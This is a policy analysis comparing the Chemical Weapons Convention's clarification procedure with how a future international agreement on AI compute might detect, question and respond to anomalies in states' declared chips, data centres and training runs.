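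Governments often turn to sanctions and coalitions outside the OPCW when they suspect an actual attack, as Britain and its allies did after Salisbury. In January 2018 France launched a partnership of states that promised to increase pressure on users of chemical weapons, and it had 38 members by the end of the year. American law also encourages the United States to act alone. A 1991 law applies regardless of what Russia tells the OPCW, and FDD pointed out in February 2026 that it might require Washington to reach its own determination on Navalny's death within 60 days and impose sanctions, because Washington had accepted the European findings as credible.

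States also bypassed Article IX in the case of Syria, when the Council made its 90-day demand in 2020 under its general powers in Article VIII. By then the members had a finding from OPCW staff, and a demand from the Council carried more weight than a question from one government.

### Technical assistance visits

A government that has samples, or a victim on its territory, can invite OPCW experts and get independent evidence without the suspected state's cooperation. At Ukraine's invitation, the Secretariat had made three technical assistance visits there by March 2026. The resulting reports, which the OPCW published at Ukraine's request, confirmed the presence of CS, a type of tear gas, in several battlefield samples. The Convention allows police to use tear gas against rioters but forbids its use as a method of warfare.

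In October 2023 Germany and six other states sent Russia a formal request under paragraph 2 that, according to Chalmers and Wingo, asked directly whether it had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia said it had not. It then sent Germany a request of its own, asking what information Germany had about the incidents and blaming Ukraine for them. Both governments took their requests to the Council, so states were using the Council route at least a year before the questions to Sudan. By May 2024 neither Germany nor Russia had asked for a special session.

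The visits produced better evidence than the formal request did, because laboratory results don't depend on Russia's honesty. But the results don't show who used the gas, and each side accuses the other. Only the formal request required a government to respond on that point.

Russia has also tried to get a visit. On 7 July 2025 it asked the Secretariat to send experts to check samples that, in its view, prove Ukraine used banned chemicals. The two sides were still discussing what the OPCW called "legal and technical aspects" when the Council met in March 2026. In September Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the state news agency RIA Novosti that he hoped the visit would take place, but that the talks had "many political components". By November Russia was counting on a visit in 2027, according to the newspaper Izvestia (2026).

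The OPCW team reached Salisbury five days after Britain's formal request in 2018, whereas Russia had been waiting for 16 months. Article VIII sets no deadline for a technical assistance visit, so either side can keep negotiating indefinitely, and outsiders cannot tell which side is causing the delay. An Article IX request at least produces some reply within ten days.

A visit could also have strengthened the case against Russia over Navalny's death. FDD urged the five accusing governments to request one so that the OPCW could verify their laboratory results. The Director-General mentioned no such request when describing the case to the Council that March, and the governments used Article IX instead.

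### How well do the explanations hold up?

The best-supported explanation is that private talks are usually enough to resolve honest mistakes. First-hand statements by the British and American governments support this, and the Danish case fits it well. It doesn't explain the cases of Iran and Russia, where private talks failed and the United States still made no formal request of its own for many years.

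Chalmers and Wingo think publicity is a large part of why states avoid the formal procedure. A state can correct a small error in private without "risking the political damage" of exposure, while a formal request puts both sides on "a very public stage". They infer this from a handful of cases. Publicity is a good reason to avoid the Council route but a weaker one to avoid a bilateral request under paragraph 2, which two governments can keep private. A dislike of publicity also can't explain American policy towards Iran, since the United States was publishing its accusations.

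The ten-day limit probably matters too, though more to the state that has to answer. None of these official papers gives it as a reason outright. The British paper comes closest, mentioning the limit when it describes Britain's informal approach. Ten days is very little time to search military archives from the 1950s, and a rushed answer might create new doubts. A government that wants a corrected declaration may get a better one by allowing more time.

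Article IX does not require an asking state to do anything after the tenth day. Some people also suppose that the deadline deters states from asking, because they would have to escalate or visibly back down when the answer arrives, but no official seems to have given this as a reason, and recent practice counts against it. The 45 states that questioned Russia in 2021 repeated their questions once and stopped, and the African states that questioned Sudan did not take their requests any further either. The suspected state can then claim that it has satisfied everyone, but governments have evidently been willing to accept that.

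The need to protect intelligence explains the lack of challenge inspections much better than the lack of formal clarification requests. American officials use secret information to judge compliance, and they keep part of their findings in a classified version of the annual report. But a clarification request doesn't have to include evidence. Although a precise question can reveal what the asking state knows, the suspected state learns just as much when a diplomat asks it in private. The formal procedure adds a risk only if the question reaches other governments that should not see it.

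A state that makes a formal request risks receiving counter-questions, at least from Russia, which responded to the formal requests of 2021 and 2023 with questions of its own. Chalmers and Wingo warn that nothing limits the number of questions or the amount of material a state can submit. They cite Russia's 2022 allegations under the Biological Weapons Convention about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Russia submitted 23 working papers and 184 pages of scanned documents, some of them illegible. A foreign ministry with two or three arms control specialists could hardly check all of that.

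But this can't be why governments preferred private talks in 2003, long before Russia used the procedure this way. It doesn't apply to every state either. Britain wrote in its 2003 paper that it had received questions about its own former weapons factories and welcomed them. There is no public sign that Sudan sent questions back to Mauritania, Chad or Benin in 2025.

The last explanation is that a formal request can't compel a full answer. None of the formal exchanges that Chalmers and Wingo studied clearly established whether the accused state had complied. In 1997, for instance, Cuba used the Biological Weapons Convention to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. The United States produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications, but the members who reviewed the case could not reach a definite conclusion.

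Private talks can't compel an answer either, so this limit alone is no reason to prefer them. But it does explain why a government might not bother with a formal request after private talks have failed. If Iranian officials had been unhelpful twice in person, American diplomats had little reason to expect more from a written reply. A formal request would still have given them a documented answer to compare with later evidence, which seems worth the effort of writing a letter.

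A formal request can also produce a lot of detail when the state is willing to give it. In November 2010 the United Kingdom (2010) published its response to a request under paragraph 2 about chemical weapons its forces had found in Iraq, without naming the state that asked. British troops had blown up 21 old munitions in 2006, and Britain did not tell the Secretariat until 2009. Britain answered the factual questions with the dates, the numbers and type of munitions, the method of destruction, three photographs and laboratory test results. It withheld only the exact locations, because insurgents might use them to look for more weapons. It also rejected the claim that it should have submitted a destruction plan, so the two sides may still have disagreed about the law.

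### The cases that leave no record

The formal procedure looks like a failure partly because of which cases reach it. Chalmers and Wingo describe the Navalny request of 2021 as the first formal use of Article IX, but Britain had published its reply to a formal request in 2010, and Russia had sent Germany a formal request in 2020. Specialists can miss even requests that left published documents, so nobody can expect to count the confidential ones.

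Suppose, for illustration, that governments have 100 doubts about each other's declarations. They settle 80 privately, drop ten, and send formal requests about the other ten, only one of which leads to a satisfactory answer. Asking has resolved 81 of the 100 doubts. But an observer who sees only the formal requests, which concerned the states least willing to answer, would conclude that asking fails nine times out of ten.

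The American reports have the same bias. They cover countries about which the United States still has concerns, and each edition is meant to avoid repeating old information, so a country whose problem is solved tends to disappear from later reports. The 2011 report covered six of the 188 States Parties at the time, and it gives no count of the doubts about the others that American diplomats had already settled.

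It is unclear whether most private talks succeed, because failed talks can stay secret too and almost all the evidence of success comes from governments describing their own diplomacy. Those governments can also be wrong. In August 2011 the State Department still treated Libya's disclosures as major progress towards full compliance. Later that year Libya's new authorities declared 517 shells and eight bombs that the Gaddafi government had apparently left out of its declaration, despite nine months of talks and three weeks of visits.

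A fairer comparison of formal and private requests would look at equally difficult cases. Private talks did not settle American doubts about Iran, Russia or Myanmar, and formal requests did not settle other governments' doubts about Russia. Easy cases have mostly gone through private channels, but Britain gave a detailed answer in the case about Iraq, which is the closest to a moderately easy formal case. The outcome seems to depend much more on whether the suspected state wants to be open than on which route the asking state chooses. The public record therefore gives little reason to think that formal requests work worse than private ones.

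### Does the procedure need more use, or should states keep it in reserve?

One view is that disuse weakens the procedure. If states send formal requests only about poisonings and gas attacks, and never about ordinary errors, any request will look like an accusation. Britain came close to this view in 2003, when it said all States Parties must use the consultation procedures because this would make declarations more accurate and deter cheating. Without practice, officials also have no shared idea of what a normal request looks like. States preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has a similar procedure and is not yet in force, began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002 but shelved the work a year later.

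The opposing view is that a formal procedure is most useful as a threat, because a state may answer a private letter if it knows a public request could follow. Britain's 2003 paper supports this view as well, since it reserved formal steps for states that would not cooperate. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that the United States and Britain may have used such a threat in the early 1990s, when they suspected that Russia had inherited a secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, they could have called a formal meeting and presented their intelligence to all the members. Russia instead agreed in 1992 to private talks and site visits. This is only a guess about American and British motives. At best, the threat got Russia to talk but not to disclose everything, and the arrangement had collapsed by 1995 with many questions unanswered.

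The requests of 2025 and 2026 weaken both views. The procedure is no longer really in disuse, and three African governments showed that it isn't only for Western states confronting Russia. Sudan and Russia both answered early, which suggests that governments still take the duty to reply seriously. But both cases concerned alleged attacks, and the questions came after other governments had made public accusations, so the cases did nothing to make a formal request seem routine. A state that receives one about a missing factory or a mismatched tonnage will probably still take it as a hostile act.

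The Sudan and Russia cases weaken the argument that the formal procedure is useful as a threat held in reserve. A threat works only if its target fears the consequences, and other governments can now see that a denial within ten days can be enough to leave a case open indefinitely. Sudan later said it was willing to work with the OPCW, but it was also facing American sanctions and damaging press reports, so the formal requests may have had little influence on that decision. The threat could still work on states that care more about their reputation, such as one that has made an embarrassing mistake and would rather correct it quietly, but the evidence would be in letters that neither side has any reason to publish.

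## What would count as an anomaly in declared AI compute?

An anomaly in declared AI compute is a mismatch between a state's reports about its chips, its computing sites or their use and other evidence. Sales records, electricity use, workload records and satellite images could reveal one. Most anomalies would probably be innocent, because violations should be rare and every check sometimes raises false alarms. If inspectors checked 500 sites a month with fairly good tools, fewer than 3% of their alarms would point to a real violation.

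Engineers count AI compute in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A modern AI chip can perform about a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) of them a second. A site's total depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, how long they run and what share of their top speed they reach. That share can range from below 1% to about 90%, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), so a count of chips gives only a rough idea of the work they do.

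As of early December 2026, no international agreement obliged states to declare any of this. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals, none of them in force. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US rule required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

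Suppose an AI compute agreement required each state to declare its large computing sites, the number and type of chips at each, and whether the chips mainly train new models, run finished ones for users (inference) or do something else. The agreement would also limit large training runs. Four kinds of mismatch could then arise.

| Mismatch | Innocent causes | Guilty causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records show more chips than the state declared | Failed chips, repairs, spares in a warehouse, resale, clerical error | Someone sent chips to a hidden site |
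| A site has more power or cooling than its declared activity needs | Hot weather, inefficient software, equipment installed early for future chips | The site has undeclared chips or does undeclared work |
| Workload records or network traffic do not fit the declared use | A new customer, a software update, a faulty sensor | The operator is training a model in secret |
| A satellite image shows an undeclared site | A bitcoin mine, an unfinished building, a wrong address in the declaration | The state is hiding a data centre |

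### Chips that do not add up

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. Manufacturers' records could therefore provide a check on a state's declaration, much as an importer's figures do for chemicals.

Outsiders can already reconstruct part of that account. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It matched only about three million, or 15% of the world total, to specific data centres, using a catalogue that covers only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

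An error of 1% in a total of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, as many as there are in xAI's Colossus in Memphis, one of the largest training clusters in operation. Inspectors who ignored every 1% discrepancy in a big country's total could overlook a large hidden cluster, so they would do better to compare serial numbers site by site.

Even then, some explanations would be hard to check. An operator that bought 50,000 chips and scrapped 1,500 would honestly declare 48,500. Inspectors could count the broken chips if the operator had kept them, but if it had sent them to a recycler, inspectors would have trouble confirming the explanation, much as the OPCW team in Syria did when it went looking for 75 cylinders and was shown a scrapyard.

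### Power and cooling

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment indicates roughly how much power it can use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how Epoch AI counted the cooling units at Colossus and estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts (MW). The published figure of 300 MW was within that range, but the range is so wide that a site could declare 300 MW and use 500 without contradicting the estimate.

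Analysts get clearer results from objects they can count. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs of Colossus in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15. The company began removing turbines after local residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs showed that xAI had breached its permits, but they couldn't have shown what the chips were computing.

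The same study describes a discrepancy in the United Arab Emirates that was probably innocent. In April 2025 the data-centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. The company may have been too optimistic, or it may have meant something else by "steel structures". If the UAE had declared the site unfinished, an analyst who trusted the press release would have raised a false alarm.

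An electricity meter at the site would be more precise, but inspectors would still have to convert power or running time into FLOP. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which inspectors calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and compare this with the chip-hours the site actually used. The inspectors assume efficient software, so that a cheating operator can't hide work by claiming its software is inefficient. Suppose they assume that the chips reach 50% of their top speed, but an honest operator manages only 40%. The declared work would then account for only 40/50, or 80%, of the chip-hours used. At a site with 10,000 chips, the work of 2,000 chips would appear to be undeclared, although the operator had hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use realistic estimates and help operators improve their software.

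### Use that does not match the declaration

Training and inference leave different patterns in a chip's power use. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a computer program could tell them apart using nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the program separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training runs. When training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

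These readings have a serious weakness as evidence against a state because the operator controls the software that produces them. An operator could report invented figures or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and used it to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The inspectors would own such a sensor but would need access to the site to install and protect it.

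*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that used a similar sensor but was trained only on the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is an excellent result for one chip running a small model, but if each chip at a site of 10,000 set off false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but inspectors would still have to combine the signals from many chips before they questioned a government.

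The same experiment showed how an honest omission could look like cheating. When the recordings of permitted work included no idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A state that forgot to declare a routine activity could cause false alarms in the same way.

A meter for the whole site would be easier to install. About once a second in a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. With a full day of data, they cut the rate to 0.1% and still detected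 at least 87% of the runs that used the best disguise they found. These results come from simulated data centres, and other equipment with a regular one-second cycle can also trigger the meter.

Inspectors could learn more from devices that intercept data passing between chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the design of suitable devices as an open problem, and they thought the most thorough version would require new hardware next to the chips. They did not report any measurements of that version's accuracy.

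Even an accurate detector can't show whether a change of use was dishonest. A cloud company might declare that its chips run chatbots and then rent them to a new customer that trains models. The declaration would be out of date, but the training might be well within the limit. Outside analysts often can't identify the customer. Epoch AI acknowledges that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

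### An undeclared site seen from space

Large data centres are much easier to recognise in satellite images than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable recognition at about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. One image-recognition program they cite identified every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW limit rests on a single small study, so it could easily change.

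Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI told 404 Media that its searches could miss many sites below 100 MW because no news report or database mentions them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if a state concealed it.

Large sites that are found may have nothing to do with AI. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that showed heat from its cooling systems and substations. Heat is good evidence that a site is running, but an AI data centre would give off heat too. A government could resolve this kind of anomaly fairly easily by inviting someone to look inside. Scher and Thiergart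 (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue more generally that inspections can often make up for missing technology.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors check each of 500 declared sites once a month, or 6,000 checks a year, and two of those checks coincide with a real violation. The method detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites.

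The inspectors can expect 1.6 true alarms a year (80% of 2) and about 60 false ones (1% of 5,998). Only about 1 in 39 alarms (2.6%) would be a real violation, even though the method is right about 99% of the time.

The table shows what happens when the method changes and everything else stays the same.

| Method | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
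| 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 60 | 1.6 | 2.6% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 60 | 2.0 | 3.2% |
| 98.9% detection, 3.06% false alarms, as Rahman and Tajdari measured for single runs | 184 | 2.0 | 1.1% |
| 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 6 | 1.6 | 21% |

Perfect detection would hardly help, because nearly all the alarms come from honest sites. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, but inspectors could lose that benefit by checking more often. Checking every site daily with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 180 false alarms a year, three times as many as checking monthly with a rate of 1%.

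A second source of evidence makes a much bigger difference. If the inspectors followed up every alarm with an independent check of the same quality, about 0.6 false alarms and 1.3 true ones would remain, so 68% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the inspectors would miss more violations, and the two checks would have to fail for different reasons. Inefficient software might distort estimates based on both power meter readings and chip-hours, but it would not affect sales records.

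The first question about an anomaly should therefore be routine and easy to answer. It should describe the mismatch and ask for an explanation, without suggesting a breach. Baker and colleagues also put a simple request for clarification first among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence. If each answer took ten working days of staff time, the 60 false alarms would take only 600 working days a year, or nearly three full-time jobs spread over all the states. Shutting down a site after each alarm would cost far more, and honest operators would bear 97% of that cost.

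The question should also be private at first. If an AI agreement copied paragraph 6 of Article IX and informed every member about each request, all members would see honest states questioned about five times a month in total. Governments would either resent the procedure or stop paying attention to it, and either reaction would help a real violator.

These averages should not decide every case. For example, an undeclared site with rows of cooling towers calls for a more pointed question than a brief rise in power at a declared site.

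### How chips compare with chemicals

Chips are easier to count than chemicals. They are separate objects made in a handful of factories, and nobody can dilute them or use them up in a reaction. Chlorine has thousands of ordinary buyers, whereas high-end AI chips have a fairly narrow use, and large numbers of them need a lot of space and power. Inspectors could therefore keep accounts of chips that resemble those for nuclear material more than the OPCW's records of chemicals. They couldn't do the same for data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because these take up almost no physical space and anyone who has them can copy them.

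Whether chips are easier to hide depends on how many a violation requires. A perfume bottle held enough nerve agent to kill, but a violator would need thousands of AI chips and several megawatts of power to train one of today's leading models in a useful time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this advantage for detection will shrink as better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute.

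Computing work is much easier to move than chemical production. A company can rent chips in another country and send its program there in minutes, with no shipment for a customs officer to inspect. Harack and colleagues advise planning for developers to be able to split a training run among several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Each site might then look too small to matter.

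The biggest difference is that nerve agents leave traces that inspectors can still find years later, as they did in Syria, while a chip that has finished training a forbidden model is physically the same as one that has spent the month answering customers' questions. Unless someone recorded the work at the time, inspectors who arrived later could count the chips but not tell from them what they had been used for. They would have to rely on electricity bills, saved files and the people involved. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, all of them potential witnesses, but Baker and colleagues expect such projects to involve fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

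## How long should a state have to explain an anomaly in its AI compute?

A single ten-day deadline, like the one in Article IX, would give a large cluster enough time to finish a forbidden training run, but an honest government may need longer than that to question a private company and check its answer. Four deadlines would work better: a few hours each to secure the records and acknowledge the question, one to ten days to provide the basic facts, and about a month to provide the full explanation. The largest clusters can do too much computation even in a day, so the agreement would also need a way to stop a disputed job while the state prepares its answer.

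### What a delay costs

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and running at 40% of that speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. That comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, 3.5 × 10²⁵ in the ten days Article IX allows for an answer, and 2.1 × 10²⁶ in the 60 days before a state can ordinarily ask for a special session of the Conference.

The speed in this example is roughly that of NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, working with 16-bit numbers. An operator can get more out of the same chips by using less precise 8-bit numbers and keeping the chips busier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s used this way would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 100,000 of them would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day,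 two and a half times the figure above. Newer chips are faster. If each chip were four times as fast as in the first example, the cluster would perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a day, 1.4 × 10²⁶ in ten days and 8.3 × 10²⁶ in sixty.

How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They set the limits low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the model becomes dangerous. Existing laws use higher thresholds, which trigger duties instead of a ban. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶, according to TensorFeed. The table shows how soon 100,000 chips would reach each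 threshold.

| Mark | FLOP | Chips as in the first example | Chips four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Ban in the same draft | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 21 hours | 5 hours |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | 17 hours |
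| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 7 days |

A state that started a run on the day it received a question would still be well short of 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of its ten days if it used the slower chips. With the faster chips, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP three days before the deadline. These figures are harder to compare with the largest runs of 2026, because developers often don't publish how much compute they use.

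AI systems can also do a great deal in a few days once they exist. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new model, and on 1 September it set groups of AI agents running on that model to work on famous open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of roughly 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open for some 90 years, about 88 hours later. A computer-checked version of the proof took another 17 hours. If another government had asked about the training run on the day it began, with a ten-day deadline for a reply, the answer would have been due on 7 September, two days after the agents found the solution.

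The agents spent those 88 hours using the model, which a limit on training compute would not have covered. But the example shows why it may be too late to stop a forbidden training run once the run has produced a capable model. By then the developer may have started using the model or copied it to another site.

### What an honest state needs time for

Suppose power meter readings suggest that a site declared for inference has spent three days training a model. The ministry that receives the question probably doesn't run the site, so it has to contact the company that does. The company compares the times of the readings with its job records, which list the programs that ran and the chips they used. If the company rented the chips out, only the customer may know what the program was for, and the customer may be in another country. A company with good records could find the job in an afternoon,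 but might need several days to get a reliable account from the customer.

The company's lawyers will also resist sending its training code and data to a foreign government, because these contain trade secrets that could show a competitor how it builds its models. The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with a similar problem by letting inspectors review code and data at the site but not remove storage devices or data. Arranging such a visit takes time, but the company could state how many chips the job used, and for how long, without revealing its methods.

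Finally, the state has to check the answer before sending it. If the company reports that the job used 4,000 chips and a later count shows 4,600, the other governments may suspect a lie, even if someone just forgot to count the jobs that crashed and restarted.

Laws on AI incidents give companies similar amounts of time. SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, allows 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. It also lets a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both laws, so at least one large developer has procedures that a government could build on. The comparison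 isn't exact, because these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, while a government may first hear of an anomaly when another state asks about it.

States could save time by filing more information in advance. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute before starting any run above 10²² FLOP. They would also update a register of their chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A state would then only have to explain differences between these filings and the evidence. Broken chips would also count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, so a state couldn't explain missing chips by saying it had scrapped them.

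### Four deadlines instead of one

A state can do some parts of this work within hours, but others take weeks, so each part should have its own deadline. The table shows one way to do this. The draft by Scher and colleagues has separate deadlines for acknowledging a request and for clarifying the matter. The rest of the scheme, including all the times in the second column, is a suggestion without a published source.

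| Duty | Suggested time limit | What the state does | Closest published proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the records | At once, with confirmation within 12 hours | Orders the operator not to delete or alter anything about the job | Designs for recording devices, but no deadline |
| Acknowledge the question | 12 hours | Names an official who can answer, and reports whether the job is still running | 36 hours (Scher and colleagues) |
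| Give the basic facts | 1 to 10 days, depending on size | States who ran the job, on how many chips, from when to when, and for what kind of work | 5 days for the whole clarification (Scher and colleagues) |
| Explain fully | 30 days | Accounts for the mismatch, with records that inspectors can check | None |

Twelve hours should be enough for an acknowledgement if each government keeps an official on call, as it would have to anyway to receive inspectors at short notice. In the 36 hours that Scher and colleagues allow, the cluster in the first example would perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit in their draft.

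The deadline for the basic facts should depend on how quickly the disputed chips could break the agreement. If L is the agreement's limit in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed it reaches, the chips need L / (N × s × u) seconds to reach the limit. A simple rule would give the state a tenth of that time, but never less than one day or more than ten. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and the slower chips, the rule gives these results:

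| Disputed chips | Time to reach the limit | A tenth of that time | Basic facts due within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 10 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 2.9 days |
| 500,000 | 5.8 days | 14 hours | 1 day |

This assumes that the disputed job began when the state received the question. It may have begun much earlier, so the calculation should start from the last time inspectors confirmed what the chips were doing. If they last checked the 100,000-chip cluster 20 days ago, it could already have performed 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could reach the limit in another nine days. A tenth of that is 21 hours, which is less than the one-day minimum, so the state would have one day.

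The deadline should also depend on the kind of anomaly. A state can have the full ten days to explain a wrong serial number or a misspelt address, because a delay gives it no advantage. If 50,000 chips are missing from its register, the state should give a quick first answer, since it only has to report where they are. An undeclared site should always have the one-day limit, because nobody outside the state knows how many chips the site holds, and the state needs very little time to report whether it is a data centre, a bitcoin mine or an empty shell.

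These deadlines would have to get shorter over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. On that trend, a run that takes 29 days now would take about ten days on the same chips a year from now. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of two countries that pause their AI development while the supply of chips keeps growing. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

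The same figures suggest that Article IX's sixty-day period is a bigger problem than its ten-day deadline for an answer. Ten days is about 6% of 5.7 months, which a leading country could probably tolerate. Sixty days is about a third, and it passes before anyone has decided what to do. But the figures come from a model of a race between two countries, and a government that fears a single dangerous training run has much less time.

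### Keeping the records

Chips keep no trace of past work, so an anomaly may be impossible to explain once the records are gone. Operators routinely delete logs to save space, and before anyone asks about an anomaly, an honest operator might delete the evidence that would clear it. An agreement should require operators to keep certain records at all times. If states updated their chip registers every 90 days, 90 days would also be a sensible minimum for keeping each record.

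*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists chip activity logs among the records inspectors could examine at a data centre. Job records, power readings and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) would also be useful. The operator could keep all of these and regularly send the international body a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that doesn't reveal them. A file that is changed later no longer matches its hash, so the body could check whether a record had changed since the operator sent the hash, but not whether it was accurate to begin with.

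For that, the inspectors need a source the operator does not control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture the data entering and leaving a cluster, in a way both sides could trust, and keep it for later checks. If an operator claimed a job had answered customers' questions, inspectors could look for the questions and answers in the captured traffic. The device is only a schematic design so far, and it would not help with a site the state had never declared.

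### Stopping a disputed job

If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, 100,000 chips could exceed it in seven hours, before the state had acknowledged the question. No deadline for a written answer can prevent this. The agreement would need inspectors or meters to monitor the largest clusters continuously, and the power to pause suspicious jobs.

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes three such powers. The technical body could pause a run if monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour. A state that discovered a run above the thresholds would have to report and halt it. If inspectors could not be sure that chips were doing only permitted work, the state would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. None of these powers depends on a clarification request, so a rule allowing a hold over an unexplained anomaly would be new.

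A hold is expensive, and most anomalies have innocent explanations. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $2.1 million of their value, and a three-day hold wastes about $6.4 million, not counting the building, the staff or the delay to the company's work. In the earlier example of 500 sites, inspectors had about 60 false alarms a year. If each one stopped a cluster of this size for three days, the total would be about $385 million a year. If inspectors ordered a hold only after a second, independent check had also raised an alarm, there would be 0.6 mistaken holds a year, costing less than $4 million. Inspectors should therefore order a hold only when a second check has also raised an alarm and the chips could reach the limit before the full explanation is due.

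Inspectors also don't always have to stop all of a company's computing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025, so Scher and colleagues point out that slowing the connections between chips would prevent training but still allow inference. The company could keep serving customers while it explained what else had been running. If inspectors stop a training run, the operator can save a checkpoint first and resume from it later, so an innocent company loses time but very little work.

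A fund that all members pay into could compensate operators whose explanation proved correct, and recover the money from an asking state that had acted in bad faith. If innocent operators bore the whole cost of mistakes, a government could use false suspicions to slow down a rival's companies, and if the asking state always paid, poorer countries would be afraid to ask. The hold should also end automatically, for instance after seven days, unless the international body renewed it. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar safeguard for emergency changes to its thresholds, which lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

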